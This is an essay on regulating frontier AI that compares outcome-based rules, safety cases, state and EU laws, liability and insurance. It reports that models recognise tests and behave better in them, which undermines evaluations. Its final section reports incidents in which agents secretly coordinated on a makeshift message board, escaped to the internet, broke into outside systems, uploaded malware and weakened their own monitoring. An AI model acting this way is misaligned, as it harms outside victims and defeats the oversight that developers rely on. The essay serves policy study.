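In all these cases, the outcome-based rule required regulators to know whether a result had been achieved, not how to achieve it. The EPA did not have to know how to build a clean diesel engine, but it did have to know what the engine emitted on the road, which is usually much easier to find out. Driving two cars was enough to expose Volkswagen, but no amount of driving would have shown officials which engine design was best. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, still thinks outcome-based rules have a place, but warns regulators not to assume that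 they work just because the theory is attractive.

### Measuring the danger of an AI model

Anyone with the right instruments can measure a diesel car's exhaust whenever it runs, but the worst AI accidents may happen once or never. Coglianese and colleagues note that regulators can't directly measure safety against rare catastrophes, such as a nuclear meltdown, and have to rely on predictions instead.

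If a failure has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. So if testers make 300 attempts to break into hospital computers with a model's help and never succeed, they can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate for attempts of that kind is below 1 percent. That experiment is practical, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives as an example of a possible safety target a yearly chance below one in 10 million that a model causes an event killing 1,000 people or more. Establishing that by observation alone, at the same confidence level, would take about 30 million years without such an event.

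Developers therefore measure a proxy, such as whether a model has a dangerous skill, and argue from the result that a catastrophe is unlikely. One participant in the workshop on outcome-based rules worried that such predictions encourage "legitimate self-delusion," in which a firm interprets its own data in a way a disinterested examiner would not. A firm can do this without lying, because it has a product to sell and the assumptions that favor the product look reasonable to the people who made it.

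The arithmetic also assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. An AI model can learn to tell a test from real use without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to tell a laboratory from a road. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave leading models records of tests and of real use. The models told the two apart far better than chance, though less well than people did.

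A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions against their users' wishes. The models took far fewer such actions in tests afterward, but they mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Further experiments indicated that this recognition reduced the misbehavior, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often and that reliable safety testing before release has become harder.

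More testing does not solve this problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share f of real situations, recognizes a share r of tests as tests, and always behaves well in those. Testers will then see misbehavior in a share f(1 − r) of their tests. If f is 2 percent and r is 90 percent, they will see it in 0.2 percent of tests, a tenth of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 2 percent.

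A test that reveals a danger is more trustworthy than one that finds none. If novices break into a well-defended system with a model's help, the model has the skill, even if it detected that it was being tested. If they fail, the model may lack the skill, it may have performed below its ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough. An outcome-based rule is therefore better at keeping some dangerous models off the market than at showing that the remaining ones are safe.

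Developers can also compare test results with samples of real use, as the researcher did with the two Volkswagens. If a filter blocks 99 percent of requests for attack code in tests but only 80 percent after release, the gap will soon show up in the records. This works for failures that happen often enough to count.

### Safety cases

When no single measurement is enough, a regulator can ask for a safety case. Buhl and colleagues define this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. They contrast it with a checklist, since a developer could complete every item and still have a dangerous model. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its precautions are sufficient, and reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them.

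A safety case has four parts. For the model that can write attacks on hospital computers, they might look like this:

- The objective is the result to be shown, for instance that novices with access to the model break into hardly more hospitals than novices without it.
- The argument divides the objective into smaller claims. The developer might claim that its filter stops nearly all requests for attack code, that its staff quickly catch customers who get past the filter, and that thieves can't steal the model.
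- The evidence supports each claim, with results from outside testers who attacked the filter, for example.
- The scope states when the argument holds. It might cover access through the developer's own servers for one year, and lapse if the developer gave the model new tools or somebody published a reliable way around the filter.

Safety cases spread through the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s made people doubt that following design rules made a plant safe. They are now a recognized best practice in Britain. Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little evidence of how effective safety cases are, though most practitioners think they work. Critics argue that a good safety case is so hard to write, and a bad one so hard to detect, that the practice creates false confidence.

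The easiest argument to support is that a model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues expected the first safety cases for AI to rely on this argument, and warned that it would stop working as models improved. Developers can no longer use it to rule out serious harm from hacking by the strongest models, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They have to argue instead that the safeguards will hold or that the model can be trusted not to misuse its skill. In 2024 there were no well-established methods for supporting either claim, and Westover doubts that anyone can yet make a convincing case for a dangerously capable model.

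Buhl and colleagues also set out when a regulator should prefer safety cases to specific rules. Safety cases have the advantage when:

- experts aren't confident which precautions work
- rules are slow to change once they are in force
- developers know much more than regulators
- the activity is very risky
- the law covers only a few developers, and they can afford the cost

They think most of these conditions probably hold for frontier AI. They are more cautious about the level of risk, on which experts disagree, and say only that it may be high. They think rules are hard to specify because AI changes quickly, has many uses, and works by mechanisms that even its makers don't understand.

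The condition that developers know more than the regulator also makes it harder for the regulator to find the flaw in a safety case. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator that no longer has to work out good precautions for itself may also lose the expertise it needs to judge other people's. They cite tacit knowledge as one reason developers will stay ahead of regulators, but a safety case is a written document, so whatever an engineer can't put into words will be missing from it too. They find it hard to imagine a system that people have good reason to trust but can't make a written case for. The more worrying possibility is that an engineer has a vague sense that something is wrong, which the safety case will leave out.

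Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators write specific rules for risks that are already well understood, and use safety cases for the most advanced models to learn which precautions work. Regulators could then turn the best precautions into rules for later models of similar ability. This would let them learn from developers over time, provided they could tell good precautions from bad ones.

OpenAI introduced safety cases for its own decisions in November 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Reviewing both is an improvement on reviewing releases alone. But the July attack on Hugging Face took place during an evaluation, which is how a developer collects the evidence for a safety case. A developer therefore has to contain a model before it has the evidence to judge how dangerous the model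 is.

### What the laws require

American state laws on frontier AI are mainly management-based. California's, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company assesses and reduces the risk of a catastrophe, protects its models from theft and uses outside assessors. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

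Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

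New York's amended law closely resembles California's but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also requires a safety framework and incident reports, and will add a yearly outside audit in 2028.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that don't sign must do so another way. Its safety chapter covers four main dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people. A company that signs must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test the model, and go ahead only if the risk is within that limit. In most cases it must also use independent evaluators. Before release, it gives the European Commission's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and states the foreseeable conditions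 under which the justification would no longer hold. The report is close to a safety case, except that the company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to accept it.

Under these laws, firms largely evaluate themselves. In California the developer chooses its own limits, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the results are good enough. The state can punish it for ignoring its framework or for making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't require the framework to keep the risk below any particular level. A developer that promises little is therefore less likely to be fined than one that promises a lot and falls short. Coglianese and Lazer found the same kind of incentive in rules that punish firms for not carrying out their own plans.

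Publication makes the problem less serious. Massachusetts keeps its companies' plans for toxic chemicals confidential, but anyone can read an AI developer's framework in California and compare it with a competitor's. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version with its reasons, so it can't quietly drop a promise. If OpenAI wrote its new safety-case requirement into its framework, California could penalize the company for skipping a safety case, at least until it amended the framework.

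The European system goes further because the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company that breaks the AI Act. The company still assesses itself first, but the Commission can overrule that assessment. Illinois's auditors could also be a useful check if they can judge the quality of a safety plan. If they only confirm that the developer followed it, they will be in the same position as the meat inspectors.

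## Liability as the alternative, and how much courts must know

Writing a safety rule or judging a company's safety plan takes a good deal of knowledge. Under liability, perhaps nobody in government needs that knowledge. A developer that has to pay for whatever harm its model causes has a reason to use everything it knows about preventing that harm, including things its engineers could never explain to an inspector. Damages then work rather like the price of tin in Hayek's example, because they change what people do without anyone having to collect what those people know. But this works only if the developer expects to be sued and can afford to lose.

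### What favors liability and what favors regulation

The standard analysis comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. His *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm could pay for it, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run. He concluded that societies mostly choose sensibly in leaving typical accidents to the courts and regulating many health and environmental hazards directly.

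A frontier AI developer knows more about its own model than any official does, which favors liability. But two other considerations favor regulation. A hospital may never find out which model a criminal used to attack it, and the worst disasters would cost more than any company owns.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the comparison into mathematics. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

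x + p(x)h.

A company under strict liability instead minimizes

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where q is the chance that it faces a suit after causing harm and y is the value of its assets, since it cannot pay more than it has. If q is 1 and y is at least h, the two expressions are the same. The company then chooses the best level of care, and no official has to know h. If q or y is too low, it spends too little.

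A regulator can require care regardless of a company's assets, but in Shavell's model the regulator knows only the average harm across all companies. It therefore sets one standard, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

Shavell's main conclusion was that governments should usually use both liability and regulation. A minimum standard restrains companies that liability would not, and liability pushes the riskier ones to do more than the minimum. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability. If companies have very few assets or hardly ever face a suit, liability adds nothing to regulation. Shavell also considered a regulator that knows something about the danger that companies do not. For AI, the regulator might have secret intelligence about foreign hackers, which would be another reason for a standard.

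### One danger under different rules

Suppose that releasing a model could cause $100 million of harm to hospitals. The developer can do nothing, use a well-known safeguard called method A, or use method B, which nobody outside the company knows about. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars:

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
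| None | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Method A | 3 | 4% | 4 | 7 |
| Method B | 4 | 1% | 1 | 5 |

A regulator that knows only about method A might require it, for a total cost of 7. Under strict liability, a developer that can pay for the harm bears the whole total, so it chooses method B and the total falls to 5. The court doesn't need to know about method B, only that the developer caused the harm and that the harm was $100 million.

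Negligence gives a worse result if the court, like the regulator, knows only about method A. A developer that uses method A has taken reasonable care, so it spends 3 and pays no damages. Method B would cost it 4 without reducing its damages. The developer therefore uses method A, and society is no better off than under a prescriptive rule, which has the same knowledge problem.

The form of liability also affects whether anyone discovers method B. Under strict liability, finding it would save the developer $2 million, so the developer would spend up to that much looking. Under negligence, finding it might even be a disadvantage, because a victim's lawyers could find method B in the developer's files and argue that a careful developer would have used it.

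But those same files can make a court better informed than a regulator. American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its engineers testify. Courts can also concentrate on a few cases. Shavell (2012) argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that courts can examine a defendant's conduct in more detail because they do so only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check companies that never hurt anybody.

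All this assumes that the developer can pay. If it can pay at most $20 million, doing nothing costs it an average of 2 (10 percent of 20). Method A would cost it 3.8 and method B 4.2, counting both the safeguard and the expected damages. It therefore takes no precaution, and society bears a cost of 10. A rule requiring method A would do better, despite the regulator's ignorance. The next table gives the developer's choice, and the total cost to society, for three developers that differ only in how much they can pay:

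| Most the developer can pay | Strict liability | Negligence, if the court knows only method A | Rule requiring method A | Strict liability plus a 4% limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | B (5) | A (7) | A (7) | B (5) |
| 40 | None (10) | A (7) | A (7) | B (5) |
| 20 | None (10) | None (10) | A (7) | A (7) |

Negligence does better than strict liability in the middle row because a developer that takes reasonable care owes no damages, which is worth more to it than a slightly lower chance of paying. Under strict liability, the developer would choose method B only if it could pay more than about $44 million. A low chance of being sued weakens the incentive to take care as much as a lack of money does. A rich developer that expects to pay in only one case out of five makes the same calculation as the developer in the bottom row.

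The last column combines liability with a minimum standard, as Shavell recommended, and it is at least as good as the others in every row. This result depends on the standard being outcome-based, because a developer forced to install method A might not pay for method B as well. The regulator must also be able to check that the risk is no more than 4 percent, which is practical for some kinds of hacking but not for rare catastrophes.

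### How far old law can stretch

Dickinson, who uses Hayek's argument against AI legislation, would rely instead on the common law, the general rules on matters such as negligence, defective products and fraud that judges have built up case by case. He argues that the common law has absorbed new technologies before without much change to its principles.

One of his examples is defamation. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, and a Meta model falsely stated that the activist Robby Starbuck had taken part in the 2021 US Capitol riot. Defamation law has never required a person to have written the offending words. A court can ask whether the company designed its product badly, or kept publishing the statement after learning that it was false, and it can answer either question without predicting how AI will develop.

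Accidents are harder, because sometimes nobody can find the mistake. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, the fault could lie in the code, the training data, or several systems interacting in a way nobody foresaw. Dickinson lists several ways for courts to respond:

- They can leave the loss with a victim who can't prove fault, and let people protect themselves with their own insurance.
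- They can make the manufacturer strictly liable for injuries to users and bystanders.
- They can presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness, so that the defendant has to prove it was careful. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself." Dickinson says it proved useful in the litigation over Toyotas that accelerated suddenly, where a judge let claims proceed in 2013 although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a precise software bug with certainty.
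- They can adopt a standard proposed by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm at a task than the weighted average for all the people and AI systems that do it.

Diamantis's standard requires a court to know accident rates, but not how the system works. It resembles an outcome-based rule that a court applies after the accident. It would suit self-driving cars, since people have driven enough miles to give a good average accident rate, but there is no such record for models that might help criminals shut down hospitals. Presuming that a developer was careless wouldn't help an attacked hospital much either, because criminals attack hospitals even when every developer has been careful.

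Dickinson thinks several of these options could work and doesn't choose among them, which is a fair answer to the claim that the law has nothing to offer. But the choice matters a lot, since in the example above strict liability led to method B and negligence did not. A legislature might reduce how much courts have to know by replacing negligence with strict liability for AI, but it would then be passing the kind of technology-specific law that Dickinson distrusts.

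The common law also develops only when courts decide cases, and many defendants would rather settle. Dickinson cites a suit over a driver who died when his Tesla steered into a highway barrier on Autopilot, and another from a motorcyclist hit by a General Motors self-driving test car. Both ended in private settlements, as did Starbuck's suit against Meta. The plaintiffs presumably got some money, but no court decided what a careful developer should have done.

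ICLE's *Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, a submission to the White House science office, likewise recommends applying existing law while evidence accumulates. ICLE's model is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress postponed most federal rules on passenger safety aboard spacecraft but kept companies liable for harm and required them to warn passengers of the risks in writing. ICLE credits this policy with helping to produce a thriving industry.

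The example supports ICLE only in part. Congress relied on disclosure and liability for passengers, who had agreed to the danger, but kept the Federal Aviation Administration licensing launches and enforcing safety standards to protect the general public, who had not. A hospital attacked with the help of an AI model has not agreed to the danger either.

### Medical devices after approval became easier

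Medical devices provide some of the best evidence on whether liability can replace approval. The FDA puts them into three classes. A Class III device generally needs approval based on clinical evidence. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the maker of a Class I device generally only has to register its factory. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, measured what happened after the FDA moved some types of device to a lower class between 1980 and 2015 by comparing them with similar devices whose class did not change.

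| What Rogers measured | Moved from Class III to Class II | Moved from Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Patents and new devices rose by at least 140% | Patents rose by about 62%, a result that was not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| New companies | Up 600%, from a very low base | Up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | Little change | Down 32% |
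| Serious harm | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospitalizations | Hospitalizations down 61 to 71% |

The fall in hospitalizations is surprising because it followed the removal of a safety review. Rogers attributes it to the threat of lawsuits. In the 1990s, manufacturers of many Class II devices could defend themselves in court by pointing out that they had complied with the FDA's requirements. When a device moved to Class I, its manufacturer lost that defense and became more vulnerable to lawsuits from injured patients.

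Rogers has two good pieces of evidence for this explanation. As Shavell's model would predict, the improvement was concentrated among large companies, which cannot easily escape damages through bankruptcy. And when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, after their makers had already lost the defense, safety did not detectably change. If competition or new technology had caused the earlier improvement, safety should probably have improved this time too.

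In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution raises a serious doubt about the injury figures. He observes that the FDA's database took in more kinds of reports during the 1990s, including manufacturers' reports from 1996, around the time many devices moved from Class II to Class I. Earlier records may therefore be a poor guide to what would have happened if the devices had not been moved. Rogers now also checks the share of reports that are serious, which depends less on how many reports come in, and argues that the 2015 result makes distorted reporting an unlikely explanation. These checks help, but they can't recover injuries that nobody reported at the time.

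Even if Rogers is right about devices, applying the result to AI requires a large adjustment for age. The FDA chose device types that had proved relatively safe to move to lighter classes, and the older types had better results. Rogers estimates that such a move worsened a type's safety record until the type was about 30 years old if it came from Class III, or about 63 if it came from Class II, whereas ChatGPT is four years old. The study is a reason to replace approval with liability once a product's dangers are well understood and its makers can pay for harm, but few frontier models meet those conditions. It is also a reason not to give developers protection from lawsuits in return for certification, since Rogers found that safety improved when a similar protection ended.

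### Catastrophes that no company could pay for

The law professor Gabriel Weil takes the danger of an AI catastrophe seriously but still wants to rely mainly on liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he disagrees with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until the government has a proper regulatory system. He argues that liability addresses the central problem directly because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others.

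In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer work, Weil criticizes current American law for requiring victims to prove negligence. He would apply strict liability, which already covers unusual activities that remain dangerous however careful people are. His examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

Strict liability alone would not be enough. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims, or that no victims would survive. A developer has little financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay for. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages greater than the harm a victim suffered, in smaller cases where the developer can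 still pay. The extra amount would cover the catastrophe that the developer's conduct might have caused.

Suppose a release has a 10 percent chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The developer could pay only $100 billion for the catastrophe, leaving $900 billion unpaid, or an average of $900 million per release. To make the developer account for that unpaid harm, a court would have to add $9 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, since that accident follows only one release in ten.

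The arithmetic is sound, but Weil's proposal gives up the main advantage of strict liability, which is that the court only has to measure harm that has already happened. A jury would have to estimate the chance and size of a catastrophe that did not happen. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the right addition would be $90 million instead of $9 billion, and forecasters disagree by factors that large. A licensing agency would need a similar estimate to decide how cautious to be. So for the harms that worry Weil most, his proposal has much the same knowledge problem as licensing.

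The proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening first and giving courts a reason to act. Some catastrophes might come without one and cause harm that no later judgment could reverse. The punitive award in this example might also be unconstitutional. It is 180 times the victim's compensation, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times compensation would be constitutional. Weil describes his prescriptions as much more controversial than his account of existing law.

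### Whether insurers can price the risk

Insurance could make liability work for developers with too little money to pay damages. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), announcing a talk by Weil, outlines a plan to require more insurance for more dangerous models and have courts use punitive damages for risks that no insurer can cover. Rogers would require small device makers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers could charge more for dangerous products and set their own conditions.

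The requirement matters because companies with few assets tend to buy too little insurance. Shavell explained why in *The judgment proof problem* (1986). If someone with $30,000 buys coverage for $100,000 of liability, seven-tenths of the premium goes toward damages he could not have paid himself. Shavell also warned that insurance can make people less careful if the insurer cannot see how careful they are.

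Suppose the developer in the earlier example must buy full coverage at a premium equal to the expected harm. If the insurer can recognize method B, using it lowers the premium from 10 to 1, which easily justifies spending 4 on it. If the insurer can't tell the methods apart, the developer pays the same premium either way and has no reason to spend anything. So compulsory insurance moves the knowledge problem from an agency to an insurer. This may still be an improvement, because several insurers can compete and each loses money when it judges badly.

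A law that forbids releasing a model without insurance is also a form of licensing, in which a private insurer can refuse permission. The government would still have to decide how much coverage each model needs, which requires it to estimate how dangerous the model is.

Many insurers are trying to avoid these judgments. In 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Other companies do sell AI coverage. The German reinsurer Munich Re, for instance, has insured buyers against poor performance by some AI systems since 2018.

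Insurers can learn to price frequent, separate losses, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong prices. They have more trouble with a flaw in one widely used model that injures thousands of customers at once, because when nearly all policyholders have losses, premiums from the rest can't cover them. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. American reactor operators must now buy the private insurance that is available and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and the law limits their total liability to roughly $16 billion. They also need a license, so insurance has not replaced licensing even in that industry.

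### Proving the cause, and waiting for the answer

Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to decide whether a developer was careful, but the victim still has to prove that the developer's model caused the harm. American courts normally require the victim to show that this is more likely than not. Suppose criminals would break into six hospitals in a year without an AI model and ten with it. If nobody can tell which four attacks the model made possible, the chance that it was responsible for any one of the ten is 40 percent. The developer therefore pays for none of them, although its model caused four. If there would have been only four attacks without the model, the chance rises to 60 percent, and the developer pays for all ten, although its model caused six.

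A court could instead make the developer pay 40 percent of each loss in the first case and 60 percent in the second, which would make the total correct. But to set those shares, the court would have to know how many attacks would have happened anyway. A regulator testing the model before release has to make the same kind of comparison.

When any of several developers' models could have caused a harm, a court might divide the damages by market share. California's highest court adopted this approach in 1980 for a drug that many companies had made, when the people it injured could no longer prove whose pills they had been exposed to. Applied to AI, this approach would make a developer with excellent safeguards pay for harm caused by a careless competitor's model. Records can sometimes show which model a criminal used, since a company that runs a model on its own servers may be able to find the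 criminal's requests. If the criminal downloaded the model and ran it privately, there may be no such records.

Lawsuits are also slow. In April 2019 a Tesla running on Autopilot killed a woman in Florida. More than six years later, in August 2025, a jury found the company one-third responsible and made it liable for about $243 million. Frontier developers, by contrast, replace their models several times a year.

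The delay weakens incentives less than it seems to, because a company that expects to pay damages in 2032 has a reason to be careful now. But a developer has to choose its safeguards years before courts decide what counted as reasonable care. If courts are also likely to make mistakes, the uncertainty can discourage useful products. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that in that case safety standards set in advance can encourage innovation, and that compliance should sometimes protect a company from suits altogether. Their theory is a reason to doubt that liability always leaves more room for experiment than regulation does. Rogers's evidence suggests that this protection may reduce safety.

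### Liability law at the end of 2026

Congress has not passed a general law on liability for AI, so American courts mostly apply state law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability and negligence claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The ruling was an early sign that courts may treat a chatbot as a product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the chatbot's design was defective.

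Since January 2026, a company that develops, modifies or uses an AI system cannot defend itself against liability in California by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case. California's law on frontier developers does less for victims, because only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties it sets.

Two proposals in Congress would go further. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective designs and missing warnings. The SAFE AI Act would create liability for models' unintended actions, which would suit cases like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, where no criminal was using the models.

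The European Union's most ambitious plan for AI liability was a directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

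The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people do not have to prove negligence, and a court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so patients injured when a hospital's computers failed might have a case, while the hospital could not use it to recover its own losses.

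The directive's liability is also not completely strict. Unless a member country has chosen otherwise, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. For AI, that defense could require a judge to work out what the whole field knew about a model's dangers on the day its developer released it.

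## Who has the knowledge, and can a regulator acquire it?

In 2026, AI developers often did not know what their own models had done. Critics of licensing tend to assume that developers know a great deal about a model's dangers and regulators very little, but the incident reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published that year support only the claim about regulators. The reports also give some evidence about which ways of passing knowledge to outsiders work.

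### Where safety knowledge sits

Developers hold most of the knowledge about how a model was made, including the training data, the behavior that training rewarded, and transcripts of the model's tests. Governments hold classified knowledge, such as which foreign groups are trying to steal models. Users know what a model does in their own work. Attackers know which tricks get past its filters and have strong reasons to keep them secret. Some important knowledge, such as why a model misbehaves, may not exist yet.

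Knowledge can be scattered even within one company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July attack on Hugging Face to May 12, when an AI agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a system that stored software packages. Agents turned this system into a message board, and by May 26 one had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity crashed the system on July 4, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board. Their staff rebuilt the system, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests. By July 8 agents had a new board running, and within days they broke into Hugging Face.

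Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, and the company did not connect the attack to its models until July 20. OpenAI had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An outside inspector could have helped without knowing more about AI than OpenAI did, by asking which tests nobody was monitoring.

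At Anthropic, the information was in test transcripts that nobody had read until the company began searching them on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which supplied the tests, had known this, and the two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

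In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The first search had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. After more study it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems installed it. When researchers later reran the model from points in that transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, it generally carried on unless the evidence was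 unambiguous. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, and its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had no "satisfying explanation" for two October incidents in which its agents weakened safety monitoring.

If a licensing agency had asked Anthropic in June whether its tests were sealed off from the internet, it would probably have received a sincere but false answer. This is a problem for any regulator that relies on developers' reports, and equally for the argument that developers should decide alone because they know best.

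### Whether ignorance favors experiment or caution

Supporters of experimentation can fairly say that the incidents taught developers things no committee would have thought of. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned its agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time and a task that might be impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Anthropic has since built its first hacking exercise that mixes signs of simulation with signs of reality and has no permitted solution. In that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent.

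But these were accidents, outsiders suffered the damage, and the lessons came slowly. All four Anthropic incidents involved tests from the same partner and an internet connection that should not have been there. Trial and error could not correct this mistake until someone noticed it, and the other three incidents would probably not have happened if someone had noticed the January one and closed the connection.

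Ignorance is therefore a reason for both sides to want trials that are small, closely watched and easy to stop. It also creates a timing problem, which the British writer David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, governments can still change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is hard. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) apply this dilemma to AI and conclude that regulators will have to act under uncertainty. If so, it matters a good deal how quickly regulators can learn and how easily they can change a rule.

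### Reports, evaluators and public testers

Incident reporting carries knowledge from a developer to an agency and, if the agency publishes it, to other developers. The best evidence that this works is that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that aviation investigators sort causes into levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that preceded it, the supervision, and the organization. In OpenAI's case, the agents' theft of credentials was the unsafe act, while the team's unheeded observations in May point to a fault in the organization. A report that described only the theft would have omitted the organizational fault, which is the more useful lesson.

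Reporting fails when nobody notices an incident, and also when the company prefers not to disclose it. Starting in mid-May, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI chose not to disclose the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared," and confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story (Nolan, 2026). The European code of practice might not have required disclosure either. It sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but agents editing a wiki does not clearly count as either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

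Near misses are even easier to overlook. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions faults in the company's test environments that models exploited without compromising any outside system. A law that covers only serious harm would not require reports of such cases.

Public reports can also mislead anyone who counts them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* drew 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's documents and three from an OpenAI blog post. A regulator that ranked companies by this tally would penalize the one that published the most. Aviation has a partial remedy. Since 1976, American pilots have sent confidential safety reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports promptly.

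Embedded evaluators don't have to wait for a report. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with it. The work runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides must agree to extend it. Preparing the files for METR led Anthropic to find the January incident before METR had examined anything.

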